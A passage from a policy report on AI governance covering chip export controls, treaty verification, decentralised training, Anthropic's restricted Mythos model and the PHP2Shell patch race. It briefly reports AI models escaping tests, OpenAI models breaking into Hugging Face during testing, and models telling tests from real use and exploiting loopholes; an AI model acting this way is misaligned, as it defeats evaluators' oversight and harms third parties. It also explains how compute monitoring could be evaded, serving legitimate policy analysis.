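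Both parties want tighter controls. The Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, also raised the remote use of American chips from China, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the government had allowed the sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS licensed the sale of chips like the H200, so that Congress could try to block it. BIS would have to refuse licences for more powerful chips.

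Tighter controls could slow China's laboratories but could not bring them under American safety rules. Khawam's figures imply Chinese production of about 450,000 H200 equivalents in 2026. If all those chips worked on one training run, they could perform about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 334 days, more than the estimated size of the world's largest run in mid-2026. In practice, the chips would be spread over many companies and would be harder to use efficiently than American ones. But a government determined to finance one large project could probably complete it without any American chips.

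### Lawful developers in other countries

A foreign laboratory may follow its own country's laws and still lack safeguards that another country requires. If it sells a hosted service, the second country can make those safeguards a condition of access to its market. The EU's AI Act already does this by covering any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. The threat of losing access works best when the laboratory has European customers it values. A laboratory that gives its weights away has no sales to lose. Its own government might want to restrict such releases, but China's draft rules on open-source exports would not restrict most of them.

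A government can still restrict how businesses use a foreign model. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. They called this a security risk, warned that replacing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

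Such a ban would be fairly easy to enforce, since contractors have to answer the government's questions and can lose their contracts for lying. It would do little for safety requirements in general, because it would exclude Chinese developers and leave American ones eligible regardless of their safeguards. If the aim is safer models, the government could instead admit any model that passes a published test, and apply separate rules where it fears espionage or a hidden fault. That would give foreign developers a reason to meet the standard. CAISI has already tested several Chinese models.

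Voluntary declarations are less demanding. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, because an agent that escapes from a test in one country can break into a company in another.

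The United States and China, which have the most capable AI developers, have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements. So far neither government has accepted a limit that the other could check.

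### What an agreement would have to verify

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model above 10^27 FLOP until outside testers had approved its safeguards. Each would want to know how many chips the other had, whether it had declared them all, what the declared chips were doing, and whether the tests had taken place. But neither would want to reveal its own models or military work. The UN advisers call this a trade-off between transparency and security, and note that even the location or number of a country's chips can be sensitive.

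Researchers cannot yet reliably determine a model's properties from its internal workings, so the advisers describe ways of checking the hardware and the procedures around it rather than the models themselves.

| What each side wants to know | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are, and where | Registers, inspections and location checks | Undeclared chips |
| Whether they are training a large model | Sealed meters for power and for traffic between chips | Meters cannot see the calculation |
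| Whether a model passed a test | Confidential computing | A state might break the protection |
| What happened in a very sensitive run | A neutral data centre that both sides build and guard | Rivals have to build it together |

Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, lets testers evaluate a model without seeing it or showing the developer their questions. The developer supplies the model, the testers supply the questions, and the chip runs a program that both have read and releases only the result. This would suit the biological weapons tests described earlier, whose questions have to stay secret.

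The meters rely on a difference in how chips communicate during training and ordinary use. Chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, so the training may look much like heavy chatbot use. As developers shift more effort to this kind of post-training, the meters will become less informative, and inspectors will need access to records of what each group of chips was doing.

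Experts disagree on how soon chips could carry out such checks themselves. The most optimistic estimate given to the UN advisers was that reaching large-scale production would take two years and tens of millions of dollars. The most pessimistic was that checks between rival states could never work. Even after production began, it would take years to replace enough of the world's existing chips. The advisers suggest starting with self-reporting and computer logs that are hard to falsify. These would expose careless violations but might not catch a government that had prepared to cheat.

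Belfield models his proposals on nuclear treaties. An International AI Agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would help countries share the benefits of AI and check that their national rules met common standards. A Secure Chips Agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. He also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models in one joint project with companies, which would leave fewer sites to protect and inspect. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades.

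The arrangement would appeal to a country that wants chips but has no chip industry. It would appeal much less to China, which could see it as an export control with an international name, and a joint project of America's allies might push China to speed up its own. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also limited, because inspectors can track uranium only since a bomb needs a certain amount of it and nobody can copy it. A model needs many chips only during training. A thief can copy the finished weights onto a few disks, and counting chips would not reveal the theft.

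The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft agreement in 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in declared sites open to inspection.

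These limits fit together well because somebody who stayed below the limit on chips could hardly break the limit on training. At the speed used earlier, 16 chips would need almost six years to perform 10^24 FLOP. But the training ban would apply at a tenth of the EU's threshold, and GPT-4 would have exceeded it about twentyfold by Belfield's figure. Sixteen chips fill two ordinary AI servers, so inspectors would have to visit universities, hospitals and many small firms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such a treaty. The proposal is most useful as an estimate of how much inspection a real halt would take.

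### Decentralised training and cheaper models

All these measures work best when a large run needs one large site. Developers have usually kept the chips for a run close together because the chips exchange data after every step of training. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters fill about 200 gigabytes, and sending them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds. If each step takes five seconds of computation and distant sites have to exchange the weights after it, the chips are idle about 97% of the time.

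Decentralised training reduces the number of exchanges by having each site train its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. With an exchange every 500 steps, the chips in the example would work about 94% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the method in *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). Eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training and produced a model about as good, though the models tested were small. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips spread over three continents. The run used a trillion tokens of text and about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/1,700 of the 10^26 threshold.

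A developer that split 10,000 chips evenly among ten sites would need 1.4 megawatts at each, instead of 14 at one. Satellite images and power records would be of little use in finding them. But the project would still need 10,000 chips, so registers and sales controls would lose less of their value, and ten sites employ more people who might talk. The November rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centres together. Its definition covers sites that share resources as a unified whole, but it is unclear whether that includes separate companies' data centres working together on a single run. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could clarify this.

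More efficient training is the more serious problem, because it reduces the number of chips needed as well as the size of the site. If methods become three times more efficient each year, then after three years a developer could use about 370 chips, drawing half a megawatt, to match a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today. If they become ten times more efficient each year, the developer would need only 10 chips, which draw about as much power as a few electric ovens. Better chips would lower both numbers further. Belfield conceded that large gains in efficiency or advances in distributed training would make his proposals much less attractive.

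A treaty could lower its compute thresholds as training becomes more efficient. To cover the same level of capability after three years, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 if efficiency tripled each year, and to 10^23 if it rose tenfold each year. Each reduction would bring many more sites under inspection. At the faster rate, the ten chips would fall below even MIRI's limit of 16, so its draft also restricts research into more efficient training. That ban would be far harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people could break it with a small cluster. It would also prohibit work that now makes AI cheaper for lawful users.

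## Limiting harm from AI that enforcement does not reach

Licences, fines and chip controls all fail to reach some developers. Critics often conclude that a strict law slows careful companies without affecting dangerous developers. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point against licensing in their article for AI as Normal Technology. They added that the know-how for building large language models was already widespread, and that several organisations had published their full code and training methods. The objection is partly right, because its assumptions hold for only some dangers.

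### What the objection assumes

People who intend serious harm will mostly ignore AI law, but they usually depend on suppliers who obey it. The seller of a criminal chatbot needs a way to collect payments, and a secret AI project needs chips. A rule for these suppliers can work without the offender's cooperation.

The objection also assumes that offenders can get an equally capable model without going through a regulated company. That is true for older abilities. Many free models will write a phishing email, so a law that made the five leading firms refuse to write one would mainly inconvenience their honest customers. But offenders usually can't get the newest abilities elsewhere. In April 2026, the models with the greatest hacking ability ran only on computers that their developers controlled.

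Criminals are getting better at using the AI they have. In July, Axios described an attack called JadePuffer, in which a lone hacker had AI agents write attack code, steal data and negotiate a ransom. One agent rewrote its code in 31 seconds and carried on. But the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the payment, and the hacker encrypted the data in a way that left the victim unable to recover it. The attack was alarming, but these mistakes suggest that the hacker had not caught up with the leading laboratories.

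Companies that obey the law can also cause harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a rule on containing such tests would have applied to OpenAI.

Delay can be useful even if every capability eventually spreads, which is the objection's most persuasive argument against it. For hacking, the delay is only about half a year, and its value depends on how people use the time. Dangerous capabilities tend to appear first at the few firms that the law can reach, so a government can learn of them early and prepare.

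### Preparing before a capability spreads

Defenders start preparing when a test reveals a dangerous capability, but these tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from ordinary use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. If open models trail the leading models by six months and testers detect a capability two months late, defenders have four months to prepare. Preparing too early is less risky than imposing a ban too early, because repaired software remains useful even if the warning was a false alarm.

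Once a test has revealed the ability, the developer can let defenders use the model before anyone else. For hacking, the defenders include companies that make browsers and operating systems. They can search their own products for flaws and write patches to fix them. Their customers then have to install the patches, which often takes longer than writing them.

Some dangers from AI cannot be fixed by changing software. A model might help someone design a pathogen, but that person still has to make it, and many laboratories order their DNA from companies that synthesise it. These companies can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening can stop customers even if they ignore AI laws.

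Screening DNA orders is only as effective as the least careful supplier, because a customer refused by nineteen companies can still succeed if a twentieth accepts. A customer might also split the order between companies, buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory, or use AI to alter a sequence until it no longer resembles those on the list of dangerous sequences. A screening law would have to cover every supplier and the makers of the machines, and officials would have to keep improving how orders are compared with the list as design tools improve.

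Incident plans are for attacks that get past other defences. A hospital should know which software it runs, who has authority to disconnect it, and how to treat patients while it is off. In October 2026, two critical flaws came to light in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Many operators spent the day the patches were released finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

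The plans also have to cover failures of AI itself. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

### Mythos and the backlog of repairs

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It argued that attackers could exploit a broad release, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic instead gave about 50 organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in important software.

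By 22 May these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The results show where a backlog formed.

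| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked that rating | 1,752 |
| The check confirmed a high or critical flaw | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that maintainers had asked to receive before anyone checked them. Only 14% of the 530 had a patch. That figure makes the maintainers look a little slower than they were, because many of the flaws were still within the 90 days that the industry customarily allows before a finder publishes a flaw, and Anthropic probably missed some patches released without a public notice. But some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

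A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If a small project received reports of ten such flaws on 22 May and could fix only one at a time, it would finish around 9 October. Open-weight models usually trail by four to seven months in hacking. If that held for Mythos, they would match it between early August and early November. The project might finish in time, but its users would still have to install the patches.

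Companies that fixed their own code moved much faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests that paying people to check and repair open-source software would now do more for security than a model that finds more flaws.

One critical article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, compared the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 and objected that Anthropic was promoting safety worries while withholding the model from nearly everyone. Anthropic did gain publicity, and most of the figures above are its own, but the threat was real. Independent security firms did most of the checking, and 90.6% of the flaws they and Anthropic examined were genuine.

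On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Wider access brings in defenders who would otherwise have to wait, but it makes secrets harder to keep. If each of 200 organisations had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking something important in any month, the chance of at least one leak within six months would be about 70%. Defenders can also lose access. The June export controls cut them off from a later version, Mythos 5, for two weeks.

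### The race to repair PHP

The two PHP flaws, which the press named PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in. The main source for events before the patches is *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays many of the language's developers. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attack attempts, and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records attacks on decoy servers that the company deliberately left vulnerable.

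| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer finds the first signs of one flaw, but nobody finds a way to exploit it |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif reports a way to take over servers; OpenAI independently reports the same underlying fault |
| 17 October | First known attack attempts |
| 20 October | Details leak online |
| 21 October | The PHP project releases the patches, a day earlier than planned |
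| 28 October | An attacker takes control of GreyNoise decoy servers |

The developers released patches 71 days after the August reports, eventually working day and night and through weekends. They could have started much sooner, because the security team already had several possible repairs in 2024. Each had drawbacks, such as breaking older websites. The team decided by consensus, had few people who understood that part of the code, and repeatedly stalled. The PHP Foundation called the delay a "structural failure". The repair became urgent only after someone demonstrated an attack, and it is dangerous to set priorities that way.

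Keeping the flaws secret provided most of the 71 days. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that experience in computer security favours dealing with risks openly over relying on obscurity. The PHP case only partly supports this. Outsiders could audit PHP because its code is public, but publishing details of the flaws in August would have let attackers exploit them before any site had a defence.

The secrecy failed shortly before the end. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The foundation also accused Chainguard, a software distributor, of publishing the repaired software early, which let attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

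Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the patches, but the feared wave of break-ins did not follow in the first days. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses that tried to exploit the flaws between 21 and 25 October, half of which sent a single request. The company, which sells protection against such attacks, knew of no publicly confirmed break-in. None of the public attack code worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation.

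Whittaker (2026) credited the quiet week to the coordinated release of patches to large web hosts, but also to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit (*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). By December, Irei (2026) was asking whether the industry had overreacted (*PHP2Shell postmortem*). The quiet week could mean that the danger was small or that the defence was good. The attack on GreyNoise's decoys supports the second explanation, since at least one attacker had working code within a week of the patches. Operators who took a month to update were relying on attackers not targeting them.

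Many operators may never update. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may not receive a patch. Another analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old for the project to still repair. In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of seven newly patched flaws came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

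A capable team that treats a single flaw as urgent can write a patch for it within half a year. Replacing hundreds of thousands of obsolete systems takes longer, so that work has to begin before anyone knows what the next flaw will be.

### Resilience or restriction

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond aligning the models and keeping them from people who would misuse them. They also argue that the speed of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the technology. If they are right, institutions have some time to adapt.

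On the evidence of October, Kapoor and colleagues are still largely right that resilience is neglected, though the money now on offer counts against the claim. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But committing money does not itself repair servers, and Whittaker described open-source projects such as PHP as massively underfunded. Kapoor and colleagues also have an interest in calling resilience neglected, because they are announcing their own research organisation, STABL, which will work on it.

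Others regard slowing AI as the main protection, because society could not absorb some of the harms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would halt most large training runs, fears human extinction. An engineered pandemic is a less extreme example. If 100 people are infected and cases double every week, about 1.6 million people will have caught the disease after 14 weeks. Even a vaccine developed in that time would still have to be manufactured and distributed, which takes much longer than sending a software patch to millions of machines.

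Supporters of resilience can answer that cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks work against natural diseases as well as ones nobody has seen before. They can add that a restriction protects people only while it holds. Advocates of restriction can fairly reply that these defences would reduce deaths, but not to near zero, and that a system that escaped human control might work around defences built for other threats.

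The two approaches conflict less than this suggests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", and object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Anthropic restricted Mythos so that defenders could use the delay. Suppose a hacking ability spreads after six months and defenders need nine to prepare, leaving them exposed for three. A government could close that gap by delaying the spread or speeding up repairs by three months, but a combination of the two may be easier.

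That calculation doesn't hold when preparation takes years, as it would for improving the ventilation of most schools and offices or building spare vaccine factories. A three-month delay would hardly help. Governments would have to either hold the capability back for years, which becomes harder as training gets cheaper, or start building the defences before any test has given a warning. Governments should start now, because ventilation and vaccine factories take just as long to build whether the eventual attacker is a licensed company, a criminal or a foreign state.
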